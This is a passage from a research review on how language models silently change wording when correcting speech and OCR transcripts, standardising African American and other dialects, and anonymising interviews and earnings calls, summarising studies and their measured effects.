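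The prompts also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the audio. Without the audio, Gemini was told to correct only likely recognition mistakes and to leave a passage unchanged if unsure. With the audio, it was told to transcribe the recording, using the text as a hint. The text-only prompt was stricter, which should have reduced the damage, so the wording is unlikely to explain the higher break-rates without the audio.

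A broken transcript may still have the same meaning, because the count includes differences in spelling, such as "post operative" in place of "postoperative". The percentages for the audiobooks and the medical dictation are based on few error-free transcripts. The synthetic recordings provide many more, but they use a computer voice reading encyclopedia text, which differs greatly from an interview.

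Giving a model the recording does not guarantee that its edits will improve a transcript, as two other models showed. Voxtral Small, an open-weight model, rarely edited its own drafts without the audio, improving only 1.5% to 3.8% of the faulty ones, compared with 24% to 28% for Gemini. Adding the audio did not consistently reduce the damage it did. Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested GPT Audio only on the recognisers' output and only with the audio. It made two of the three sets of transcripts worse overall, with break-rates of 21.3% and 31.4%.

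Models have done better when they had other evidence of what the speaker might have said. In *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025), GPT-4o corrected transcripts using retrieved background text, and the number of correct names, places and legal references rose from 52 of 72 to all 72. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), GPT-5.1 worked from the speech recogniser's five best guesses for each sentence. On one set of West Frisian recordings, it improved 54.9% of the sentences and made 7.5% worse. That is a good result for accuracy, but a researcher would still want to know which sentences got worse.

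These results don't suggest that most of the damage expresses a norm. Changing "hair loss" to "hearing loss", for example, doesn't make a transcript more courteous. In the synthetic recordings, correction without the audio lowered the share of specialist terms transcribed correctly from 69.0% to 66.1%, and Kudryavtsev and colleagues conclude that whole rare words were replaced. A bias towards familiar wording would produce this pattern. Silent damage is common in some settings, but most of these edits are plain errors.

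### Where norms could enter

Correct grammar is the easiest norm to detect in a model's edits. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists unrequested changes that models made when asked only to correct a speech recogniser's text. One input read "it must remember be one or the other", and the model returned "It must be remembered to be one or the other." The result is grammatical, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the speaker said it. The paper gives examples without rates, so the frequency of such edits is unknown. If a model treats unusual grammar as a recognition error, dialect speakers will lose more of their wording than others.

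The best evidence on politeness comes from written messages. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) measured how much of each social signal survived when models polished messages. It compared 14 conditions, which varied the model and the request and included one round-trip translation. For every 10% of tokens changed, messages lost 9.7 points of toxicity and 7.8 points of the politeness signal, which also covers rudeness. They lost only 2.5 points of emotional intensity and less than one point each of topic, sentiment and irony.

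This selectivity is hard to explain by random error, which should weaken all the signals at more similar rates. The figures don't apply directly to interviews, however. Someone who asks a model to polish a message may want it to be more courteous, and much of what changes in a cleaned transcript is "um" and repeated words, which contain no hostility. Researchers could run an equivalent test on speech by asking the model only to remove fillers and then having people rate how hostile each version sounds.

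Removing hesitation can affect how credible speakers seem, as well as how certain. *TalkLess* (2025), which presents a tool for shortening recorded speech, warns that even subtle edits to quoted speech can misrepresent the source's credibility. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, tested a similar effect on 74 long Japanese health videos, 64 of them false or misleading. A language model misclassified one of the 64 as reliable when given the full transcripts, and 32 when given summaries written by another model.

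The summaries contained fewer conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I feel that". Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries did not simply sound more certain. Emotional words fell from about 4.4% to 3.5% of the text, and positive ones declined by a larger proportion than negative ones, which doesn't look like softening. The experiment is good evidence that the way people talk can affect a later judgement. But because summarising removes far more than cleaning does, it tells us little about what a cleaning model would remove.

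### Interviews cleaned by a model

Few studies examine models that clean research interviews. In *Using Chat GPT to Clean Qualitative Interview Transcriptions*, Taylor (2024) compared ChatGPT with human transcription. Taylor reports that, with specific commands, ChatGPT cleaned transcripts in seconds with a word error rate of 1% and a syntactic error rate near zero. This is encouraging for routine clean-up, but 1% of a 6,000-word interview is 60 words, and their importance depends on which words they are. The syntactic error rate could also be low even if the model corrected the speaker's own grammar.

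For *CandorMD*, Lin, Sabour and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people about how doctors tell patients that something has gone wrong in their treatment. They transcribed the interviews with Zoom, then used Claude to remove disfluencies, instructing it to preserve the original meaning. They spot-checked the results and printed two randomly chosen passages before and after cleaning. Claude changed more than disfluencies in both passages.

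| Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|
| "Somebody gave you... the wrong...", corrected to "we gave you a medication" | "somebody gave you the wrong medication" |
| "try to figure out why this happened" | "to figure out why this happened" |
| "we shouldn't have" | "we should not have" |
| "of course, there's always turnover" | "With constant turnover" |
| "very infrequent" | "infrequent" |
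| "Will we bring people from different clinical departments?" | "across clinical departments" |

The first change is the most serious. The speaker was acting out a disclosure and switched from "somebody" to "we", which made the hospital responsible. The cleaned version restores the abandoned wording. This is an error under the usual rule for intended transcripts, which keeps the speaker's correction and drops the false start. The change is also value-laden by content, since people hold strong norms about accepting blame, and it favours the hospital. The cause is unknown. The model may tend to make blame vaguer, or it may just have joined the nearest fragments into a sentence.

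The rest of the passage is evidence against a general tendency to protect the hospital. The cleaned text keeps the statement that "we" gave the patient the medication and should not have. It also leaves out "try to", so the hospital now makes the firmer promise that the review will find the cause.

In the second passage, the original "of course" presented staff turnover as an ordinary fact of hospital life, whereas the model's "constant turnover" sounds like a complaint. Zoom probably mistranscribed a statement as the question about bringing people from different departments. The model replaced the question with a smooth phrase about workshops "across" departments, which loses a detail because such workshops need not bring the departments' staff together. Only the recording could show what the speaker said. Expanding the contraction changes no facts but makes the speech read more like a written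 statement.

Two passages are too few to establish a rate, but such changes are probably not rare in these interviews. If only one passage in five contained them, two passages picked at random would both contain them just 4% of the time. Lin and colleagues were looking for broad themes, such as trust and transparency, which would probably survive such edits. But a study of how often hospital staff say "we" when describing a mistake would have recorded the wrong pronoun.

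## Dialect and historical wording in language corpora

Linguists study how people use a language by searching corpora, which are collections of texts, and counting what they find. They often want to count non-standard words or old spellings, so a correction that helps a general reader can destroy their data. Expanding "shouldn't" to "should not", for example, ruins a study of contractions, though it does little harm to a study of trust in hospitals.

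### Counting non-standard forms

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, spoken mostly by African Americans. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) describes several of its features, including two that a proofreader would probably remove. In negative concord, two or more negative words express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody told me". Habitual "be" marks a repeated action, so "he be working" means that he usually works. Both features also occur outside AAE. *DrawL* (2024) lists negative concord among the features of Appalachian and East Anglian English, and habitual "be" among those of Irish English.

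Suppose a linguist wants to know whether younger speakers use negative concord and habitual "be" more than older speakers do. In this invented example, each group has written 200 sentences where negative concord was possible and 200 where habitual "be" was possible. A model then tidies the corpus and standardises 90% of the non-standard forms in both groups.

| Feature | Group | Source text | Processed text |
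|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | Younger | 80 (40%) | 8 (4%) |
| Negative concord | Older | 40 (20%) | 4 (2%) |
| Habitual "be" | Younger | 60 (30%) | 6 (3%) |
| Habitual "be" | Older | 20 (10%) | 2 (1%) |

Although the model treated both groups alike, its corrections removed the finding, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of 8 to 4 or 6 to 2. The corrections also distort other counts. If "he be working" becomes "he is working", the corpus gains a present progressive that nobody wrote, and the sentence now describes what he is doing at the moment instead of what he usually does. In a spoken corpus, counts of habitual "be" may be too low even before cleaning, because speech recognisers make more errors around it than around other uses of "be", according to earlier work cited in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American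 English* (2026).

### Which continuation a model prefers

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 tweets. The tweets come from an older collection that used location and network data to identify accounts likely to belong to African Americans. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard American English and then back into African American English (AAE), producing three versions of each.

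For the continuation test, the researchers cut each tweet and its standard version in two at matching points. They gave a model the first half of one version and asked which of two second halves followed best. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six models chose the standard "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The table shows the full results.

| Model | Chose AAE after AAE | Chose standard after standard |
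|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 30% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 40% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 66% |

Four models usually switched to standard English after an opening in African American English (AAE). Gemma 3 usually continued in AAE, and DeepSeek-R1 used one or the other almost at random, whatever the opening.

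These percentages varied with the cut points and the sentence pairs used. When the researchers cut the sentences at other points, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 60% of the time instead of 40%. They attribute the rise to awkward joins, since the mismatched half comes from a parallel sentence and may repeat or skip a word. Gemma 3's rate fell from 63% to 43% on the 2,000 pairs they used for a later experiment.

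A second measure, based on the probability a model assigns to each continuation, was more reliable. The standard continuation was more predictable for all six models, even after an AAE opening, and the difference was largest for sentences with negative concord or similar syntax. However, the AAE halves are real tweets with informal spellings, while a language model wrote the standard halves. Conventionally spelled, machine-written text is probably easier for a model to predict in any dialect, so part of the difference may be unrelated to AAE.

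Despite the study's title, none of these tests involved a model correcting or editing text. The results make dialect loss during editing plausible, but they can't show how often it happens, because a model cleaning a text can copy its wording.

De Timmerman and colleagues' results are indirect in the same way. The researchers used interviews with AAE speakers to test whether models could recognise five features of the dialect. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on achieved an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1. Yet when it wrote the next turn of the conversation, it used less AAE than the other two configurations tested. Failure to recognise the dialect therefore can't fully explain why models avoid it. But a reply in standard English doesn't change the other person's words, and is arguably what many AAE speakers want from a chatbot.

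### Sentiment labels for dialect and standard versions

The six models also labelled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The label for the AAE original differed from the label for the standard version in 15% of pairs for Gemma 3 and 53% for Llama 3.1, with the other models in between. Some of these differences could be due to translations that changed a tweet's meaning. To reduce this problem, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* introduces a measure called conditional dialect group invariance:

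cDGI = Pr(y_AAE = y_standard | y_AAE = y_back)

Here y_AAE, y_standard and y_back are the labels for the original tweet, its standard translation and the translation back into AAE. The measure is the share of tweets with the same label for the original and the standard version. It includes only tweets whose back-translation has the same label as the original and sounded natural to native speakers. Among these tweets, the labels for the original and the standard version still differed in 13% to 48% of cases.

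The condition does not remove all the noise. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would score about 0.33, so about 67% of its labels would differ even if dialect had no influence. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 often changed their label even between two AAE versions of a tweet, which suggests that inconsistent labelling accounts for part of their high figures. For the other four models, 13% to 21% of labels differed, which is better evidence that dialect had an effect.

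These results also show how standardising dialect before annotation could affect a study. As a check on the translations, the researchers ran a separate sentiment classifier on all the tweets. It labelled 3,392 of the originals positive, compared with 4,440 of the standard versions, an increase of almost a third. Either the classifier underestimates how positive the AAE tweets are, or Gemini's translations made them friendlier. In both cases, standardising the tweets before measuring sentiment would make the people who wrote them seem more cheerful.

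### Steering a model towards the dialect

The same study proposes a remedy called activation steering. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the numbers for standard texts from those for matching AAE texts and averaged the differences, which gave a "dialect direction" for each layer. They then added this direction in four layers while the model was running:

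h′ = h + β · w · v

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is the dialect direction, w is the weight given to the layer, and β sets the overall strength. Steering raised the share of AAE continuations after AAE openings by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. Choices after standard openings changed by at most 3 points. Three native speakers compared continuations for 200 AAE openings without knowing which model was steered. They judged the steered model's continuation a better match to the dialect in 73% of cases and the ordinary model's in 10%.

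Steering a model toward dialect is a poor way to clean a corpus. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, which developers of commercial models rarely provide. It also makes dialect more likely in general, whereas a corpus needs the forms each person actually used. For example, a steered model might write "ain't nobody" for a speaker who said "nobody".

### What proofreading removes

Researchers have directly tested editing on other kinds of non-standard English. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) used 450 essays by learners of English who had nine native languages among them. GPT-4o guessed each writer's native language from the original essay and from several edited versions. The table also shows each version's word error rate against a human expert's minimal correction.

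| Version of the essays | Difference from the expert's correction | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0% | 88.9% |
| Expert's minimal correction | 0% | 85.1% |
| Specialised program for minimal correction | 9.7% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to correct the grammar | 26.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to paraphrase | 54.2% | 28.7% |

The uncorrected essays were closer to the expert's version than GPT-4o-mini's corrections were. In one essay, the expert changed "searches the way how to learn english" to "searches for the way to learn English". GPT-4o-mini wrote "searches for ways to learn English", which is smoother but changes more than the grammar. This over-correction is a silent edit, because the request covered only errors. Such edits also matter more to a linguist than the requested ones. Removing the errors lowered correct guesses of the writer's native language by only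 about four points, so most of the evidence of that language is in phrasing that is unusual but not wrong.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may keep closer to such an instruction. The specialised program shows that restrained correction is possible.

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, come closer to dialect. Five small open models rewrote emails, social media posts and news texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. A program then counted how many of 108 typical expressions, such as "do the needful" and "lah", had disappeared:

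erasure rate = (M_before − M_after) / M_before

When asked to make the texts "more professional" and grammatically correct, the models removed 53% of the expressions studied. They removed markers of politeness and social relations, such as "Respected sir", most often (72%) and vocabulary least often (37%).

The paper's headline figure, an average erasure rate of 10% per text across all the prompts, is much lower than 53% and hard to reconcile with it. The corpus has 624 expressions in 1,490 texts, so many texts contain none, and the average may count these as texts with no erasures. If so, 53% is the better estimate of how often an expression is erased.

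Many of these edits were at least partly requested, since an editor could reasonably think that "professional" rules out "lah". The request to preserve "cultural voice" and regional expressions is more relevant to corpus work, but it lowered the average rate by only 29% compared with the "professional" prompt. There still seems to be no similar before-and-after test of AAE.

### Whether reward models prefer standard English

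If reward models score standard English higher, preference tuning could teach language models to favour it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of texts with the same content in standard English and African American English (AAE). For one set of pairs, a program had produced the AAE versions by applying grammar and pronunciation rules to standard texts. In that set, all 17 models scored the standard versions higher, with moderate to large standardised differences (0.44 to 1.03).

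The other set contained 2,365 texts by AAE speakers, mostly tweets, with standard versions written by people. Six reward models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The pronunciation rules may explain the discrepancy, because AAE-speaking students had rated the resulting texts only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have given those texts low scores for awkward writing rather than for dialect. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because they lacked the prompts that reward models normally receive along with a response.

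It remains uncertain whether preference tuning works against African American English. Pre-training could also produce a preference for standard English, which is far more common in the training text.

### Over-correction of scanned documents

Historians and linguists also depend on optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned pages into text and often misreads letters. Libraries hold millions of pages of old OCR output, and a language model can repair many of the errors from context. But the model may also replace an unusual word that was right with a more likely one, as it may when correcting speech transcripts without the audio.

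Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, warn that a model which silently modernises vocabulary is "not improving a transcript but altering the source". In their competition, four teams used language models to correct English, French and German texts from the 17th to the 20th century without seeing the scans. The main measure was a variant of the character error rate:

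cMER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

H is the number of characters that match the reference. The denominator includes H and the insertions, so the result stays between 0 and 1 however much text a model adds. The organisers also degraded the images of some German book pages to create different levels of OCR noise. The table shows the best result for each level.

| Image quality | Error rate before correction | Lowest error rate after correction |
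|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40% | 0.29% |
| Slightly degraded | 2.40% | 0.54% |
| More degraded | 5.46% | 0.82% |

The best correction system on each set removed about 85% of the error from the noisiest pages but only about a quarter from the cleanest, where there was little to repair and any needless edit could undo the gain. One team's small Qwen model improved far more French passages than it damaged, yet the overall error rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85%, so it must have damaged some passages badly. The winning team, from the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI, added a check for invented text, omissions and over-correction, which flagged 42% of the model's corrections at first and 6% after retries.

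The scoring ignores capital letters, punctuation and old letterforms. This suits a library that wants searchable newspapers, but a system could modernise all the punctuation without losing a point.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen ways to digitise documents, tested on modern Spanish scholarship on the Visigoths. When Qwen3 8B was used to correct the output of five extraction methods, overall accuracy fell for all five. For the best method, the share of correct characters fell from 98.7% to 82.8%.

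The prompt told the model to preserve the original content exactly but correct misspelled words. The model changed the Latin "possessores", which historians use for a class of landowners, to the ordinary Spanish "poseedores". It probably mistook the Latin for bad Spanish, which would make the change an error rather than evidence of a norm. A historian searching for the Latin term would no longer find the passage. Such substitutions can't account for the whole drop in accuracy, since the model also hallucinated errors and sometimes returned explanations instead of the text.

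### Whether modern spelling is value-laden

Researchers disagree about whether modernised spelling is an error, and how they count it can reverse a result. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o correct 18th-century English books, which often use the long s (ſ) where modern English has s. The model reduced the character error rate by 58% if the two letters count as the same, and by 35% if they don't. Older Finnish newspapers often have w where modern Finnish has v. GPT-4o improved the Finnish texts by 12% if that difference is ignored, but made them 10% worse if it is counted.

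Replacing a long s is hardly value-laden, because few people today think one form of the letter is more proper than the other. Changing a spelling can be more so. A writer in the English data says that a work of art "loses half it's value", which was an accepted way to write the possessive at the time. Changing "it's" to "its" corrects the writer by a modern rule that many people feel strongly about.

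In letters and other everyday documents, spelling can also reveal how much schooling a writer had, so correcting it makes the writer look better educated. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that models that process images and text made such corrections inconsistently when reading historical Uruguayan documents. One model corrected "avejas", a misspelling of "abejas" (bees), but kept "permamentes" for "permanentes". A linguist could not estimate how many misspellings the original contained from a text corrected this way.

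Models can also make a text look older. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports that GPT-4o inserted archaic characters into 59% of its historical Russian files. This could come from an expectation of what old Russian looks like, but not from a preference for modern standards.

Researchers do not yet know how often models change period slurs and titles when correcting OCR errors. The softened slurs in modern paraphrases make such changes plausible, but a request to correct errors leaves a model less freedom than a request to paraphrase. A model might turn "authoress" into "author" or "lunatic" into "patient", and a study of how newspapers wrote about women or mental illness would then lose that evidence. Researchers could test this by planting OCR errors near period terms in accurately transcribed texts and counting the terms before and after correction.

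### Keeping both layers

There are good reasons to standardise a corpus. *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an atlas of late medieval English that records 45 forms of "it", 64 of "she" and more than 500 of "through", which is too many to search for by hand. Mire and colleagues note that programs trained mostly on standard English are also worse at identifying parts of speech or sentence structure in African American English (AAE).

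Corpus builders usually keep the source text as one layer of the corpus and add the standardised text as another, with links between matching words. The source line below is from a 17th-century Spanish poem in which Don Quixote's horse complains that his master won't leave him a single mouthful.

| Layer | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | No | me | dexa | mi | amo | ni | vn | bocado |
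| Standardised | No | me | deja | mi | amo | ni | un | bocado |

Readers can find the line by searching for "deja", and linguists can still count how often printers used x for j. The standardised line keeps both "no" and "ni" because standard Spanish requires the kind of double negative that standard English forbids.

Dialect grammar is harder to align than spelling. "Ain't nobody told me" has one more word than "nobody told me", so the links have to connect phrases rather than single words. Habitual "be" may need a paraphrase, such as "he usually works", and someone has to judge whether it fits. The standardised layer is therefore an interpretation, but users can check it against the source. The AAE tweets and their standard translations already form a corpus of this kind.

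Keeping a transcription alongside a standardised version helps only if the transcription is faithful to the source. When a model reads a scan and modernises the spelling in a single step, the original spelling survives only in the image. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) treats transcription and standardisation as separate tasks. It illustrates the danger of combining them with a study of birth certificates, in which models trained to transcribe and standardise middle names at the same time sometimes invented one for a person who had none.

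## Anonymised text

Unlike a linguist who modernises old spellings, a team that anonymises an interview can't publish the source text beside the result, so outside readers can't check what else changed. Anonymisation is meant to remove some information, so it matters whether a model removes more than privacy requires.

### Three ways to anonymise one passage

Masking replaces names and other identifying details with placeholders. Substitution swaps them for invented details of the same kind, so the text still reads naturally. In rewriting, a model rephrases the whole passage to remove clues that a list of names would miss, such as an unusual career. The table shows each method applied to an invented interview with a tenant.

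| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Source text | "I'm Turkish, I've got MS, and that Keller at the Neukölln office lost my file, then lied about it. If my imam hadn't rung them, I'd be on the street." |
| Masking | "I'm GROUP 1, I've got MS, and that PERSON 1 at the PLACE 1 office lost my file, then lied about it. If my imam hadn't rung them, I'd be on the street." |
| Substitution | "I'm Greek, I've got lupus, and that Brandt at the Altona office lost my file, then lied about it. If my priest hadn't rung them, I'd be on the street." |
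| Rewriting | "I come from a migrant family and have a long-term illness. My file went missing at a local office, and I received incorrect information. Without help from my community, I might have lost my home." |

Masking with placeholders keeps the anger and blame in the text but removes the tenant's nationality, which a study of discrimination would need. The remaining references to the illness and the imam might still identify the tenant to a neighbour. Substitution also keeps the tone, but it gives the tenant a false ethnicity, faith and illness. Without placeholders to mark the changes, an analyst can't see which details were invented and might count the tenant as Greek.

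The rewritten version no longer describes anyone as losing the file or lying. A request to anonymise covers details that could identify someone, so privacy can justify the change to "a long-term illness". Dropping "lied" is a silent, value-laden edit because the word doesn't identify anyone, and a careful rewrite would keep it.

### Credit ratings predicted from anonymised calls

The most detailed evidence on the drawbacks of anonymising text comes from finance, where researchers remove names and dates to prevent look-ahead bias. This bias can arise when a model judges a company's old statements, because its training data may include what happened to the company later.

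Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, tested whether this also removes useful information. They used transcripts of 2,488 earnings calls, in which managers discuss their company's results. All the calls took place after the training cutoff of the model they used, GPT-4o-mini, so it is unlikely to have learned the outcomes.

They anonymised each transcript in two ways. A masking program replaced names, dates, amounts and similar details with placeholders. Separately, GPT-4o-mini masked the text and then paraphrased it if a model could still guess the company or the date, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o-mini could guess the company's name in 67% of the transcripts masked by the program but only 9% of those it had anonymised itself.

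GPT-4o-mini also read every version and estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company within a year. Wu and colleagues then used regressions to compare these scores with the actual downgrades, controlling for the company's finances. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of an actual downgrade rises when a score is one standard deviation higher.

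| Version scored | Score used alone | Score used together with the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6.1 | – |
| Masked | 4.7 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Anonymised by GPT-4o-mini | 4.9 | −0.7 (not significant) |

When a regression included both the raw score and an anonymised one, the raw score kept its predictive power (7.3 points alongside the masked score and 6.8 alongside the other anonymised score), and the anonymised score added nothing detectable. Two larger or newer models gave similar results, although the masked score from GPT-4o added a little information.

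In the paper's example, news that a firm will lay off 10,000 people suggests trouble at a struggling retailer but disciplined cost-cutting at a profitable technology company. The two announcements become identical when placeholders replace the firm's name and the number. The effect recovered to 5.8 points when the masking program left in either all numbers or all names of people and organisations, but only to 4.9 when it left in just place names.

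The masking program's output lost about as much as the language model's, although the program can't favour courtesy. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from removing context, so it isn't evidence that the model imported norms. The result isn't evidence against imported norms either, because the masking program appears to have replaced more of the text. GPT-4o-mini could have lost less through its placeholders but more by paraphrasing. Earnings calls also contain few insults to soften.

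### Displaced evidence and changed readings

To trace the loss, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each transcript on ten factors from S&P's rating method, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote the passage that best supported each score. They distinguish two channels of loss. In evidence displacement, the quoted passage disappears or another replaces it after anonymisation. In interpretive distortion, the model quotes the same passage but assesses the risk differently.

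For competitive position, only 34% of the quotes from the raw transcripts remained after masking. Masking also raised the average scores for liquidity and three other financial factors by three to four percentage points, so GPT-4o-mini rated companies as riskier when their identities were masked.

To divide the loss between the channels, Wu and colleagues averaged the factor scores for each transcript and built two hybrids. One used the replacement evidence but kept the raw scores for shared passages. The other kept the raw evidence but used the anonymised scores for shared passages. The loss from displacement is then

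D = ½ [(R²_raw − R²_replaced) + (R²_reread − R²_anonymised)]

R² is the share of the variation in downgrades that a regression explains, adjusted for the number of variables. "Replaced" is the hybrid with the replacement evidence, and "reread" is the one with the changed scores. Each bracket gives the loss from replacing the evidence, first before the readings change and then after. Displacement accounted for about 41% of the loss under both methods of anonymisation, and changed readings accounted for the other 59%.

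These percentages are shares of a small drop in R², from about 0.226 to 0.218, so modest errors could shift them considerably. Some displacement may also be spurious, because a heavily paraphrased passage can fail to match its original.

Still, interpretive distortion is a problem for interviews too, because masking the words around a sentence can change its meaning even if the sentence itself stays the same. The masked passage above keeps "I'd be on the street", but if the program had also masked "MS", a coder might read the sentence as an exaggeration instead of a sick person's realistic fear.

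### The anonymization gap

Wu and colleagues also propose a measure of how much anonymisation disturbed the score of each document, which they call the anonymization gap:

gap = |A/ρ − R|

R is the raw version's score and A is the anonymised version's score, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them across all documents is ρ, and dividing A by ρ allows for the general weakening of the signal. In the credit study ρ was about 0.9, so a transcript with a raw score of 1.5 and an anonymised score of 0.9 would have a gap of |0.9/0.9 − 1.5| = 0.5. For transcripts with a gap one standard deviation above average, the anonymised score's link with downgrades was about 37% weaker after masking and 24% weaker after GPT-4o-mini's procedure.

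Calculating the gap requires no data on outcomes. A team with hostility scores for its raw and anonymised interviews could use the gap to find the interviews that changed most. But the gap, like the correlation used for politeness in translations, doesn't detect softening that lowers every score equally, so the team would also have to compare the average scores of the two versions.

### Hate speech after anonymisation

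Hostile texts are more likely to provide evidence of a change in tone. For *TAU-EVAL* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2025), a system for testing anonymisers, the researchers trained classifiers on original texts and ran them on anonymised ones. They had eight language models from 2024 replace personal details with invented ones, using an instruction that mentioned preserving meaning and tone. For comparison, they also used Presidio, a Microsoft program that detects and replaces personal details without a large language model. The scores are F1 for toxic comments and hate speech, and accuracy for the other tasks.

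| Task | Original | Presidio | Eight language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.2 | 95.1 | 93.7–95.6 |
| Logical inference | 56.5 | 49.6 | 47.7–52.5 |
| Medical inference | 66.3 | 66.1 | 51.6–65.3 |
| Fake news | 98.5 | 97.9 | 77.1–94.8 |
| Toxic comments | 75.6 | 75.7 | 53.2–69.4 |
| Hate speech | 83.0 | 80.0 | 41.6–57.5 |

Anonymisation had little effect on sentiment classification. Scores on logical inference fell about as much with Presidio as with the language models, which suggests that the missing details caused most of the drop, as in the earnings calls. But the hate speech classifier's score fell by 3 points with Presidio and by 25 to 41 points with the language models.

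Loiseau and colleagues think the likely cause is training that discourages models from reproducing harmful content, but they did not test this, and another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt it. The same eight models rewrote the texts to disguise the author's style, with an explicit instruction to alter the tone. For every model, the hate speech score was higher after this rewriting than after the substitution of personal details. If the training were the main cause, the rewriting should have lowered the score at least as much.

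Perhaps the models anonymised too much, replacing the group under attack as if it were a personal detail, which would make hate speech hard to recognise. Softening better fits the results for toxic comments, which can be rude without targeting a group, since seven of the eight models did worse when they rewrote the style. Some of the difference from Presidio arises because it caught only 66% of the personal details in a separate test, compared with 95% to 99% for the language models. A classifier trained on original texts may also misjudge unfamiliar wording even when the hostility is still there. Human ratings of the insults before and after substitution could separate these explanations.

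A researcher could not have relied on general measures of text quality and similarity to tell which anonymisers harmed performance on the hate speech task. Loiseau and colleagues compared five of these measures with performance on each task, using a correlation that is 1 when two measures rank the anonymisers identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.88 for medical inference, but only 0.01 to 0.32 for hate speech.

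### Favourable results in customer-service chats

In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) report much better results for substitution. They ran two open models on their own computers to anonymise more than 10,000 customer-service conversations. The models replaced 99% of the labelled personal details, compared with 56% for Presidio. The sentiment label stayed the same in practically every case, and the topics barely changed. Questions about the conversations had the same answers after anonymisation 93% to 95% of the time.

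This is good evidence that substitution can preserve the subject and the facts of routine conversations. The evidence on tone is weaker because the sentiment program relies on a word list and the comparison used only three labels (positive, neutral and negative), so an insult could become much milder without changing the label. The test of answers covered 50 conversations, and the personal details in the data were synthetic. The models were also instructed to replace "numbers and nouns", with names and addresses among the examples. Taken literally, that instruction would cover "imam" and perhaps "crooks" in a tenant's answer.

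### Privacy and fidelity in research interviews

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) started with 1,250 published transcripts of real interviews about how professionals use AI. They selected 53 whose speakers a model with web search could identify, anonymised them with several methods, and tested whether three such models could still identify the speakers. Another model judged whether facts about the speaker's background, and themes that human experts had coded, were still recoverable.

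| Method | Speakers identified (of 53) | Background facts kept | Coded themes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Rewriting, short request | 11–18 | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Rewriting, detailed request to preserve content | 23–33 | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 67.4% | 95.9% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5 35B | 2–7 | 75.0% | 97.5% |

AURA, Li and colleagues' own system, looks for details that could identify the speaker, including combinations of harmless-looking ones, and rewrites only those. No method in the table lost many of the themes, such as distrust of AI or worry about losing skills. The strongest protection lost about a quarter of the background facts, mostly because it made occupations vaguer. A team could still report that people distrust AI, but might be unable to compare nurses with programmers.

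Rewriting can change the tone of a text while preserving its theme. In one example, repeated rewriting turned "I began doing computer simulations" into "computer simulations were conducted". This is harmless in a remark about simulations, but in the hospital interviews that Claude cleaned, the same kind of edit would turn "we gave you a medication" into "a medication was given" and remove the admission of responsibility.

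Raters also checked 16 passages from each of three methods for false information. They found it in eight passages produced with the short request, five with the detailed request and three with repeated rewriting. The samples are small, but invented facts are a risk when researchers simply ask a model to anonymise a transcript.

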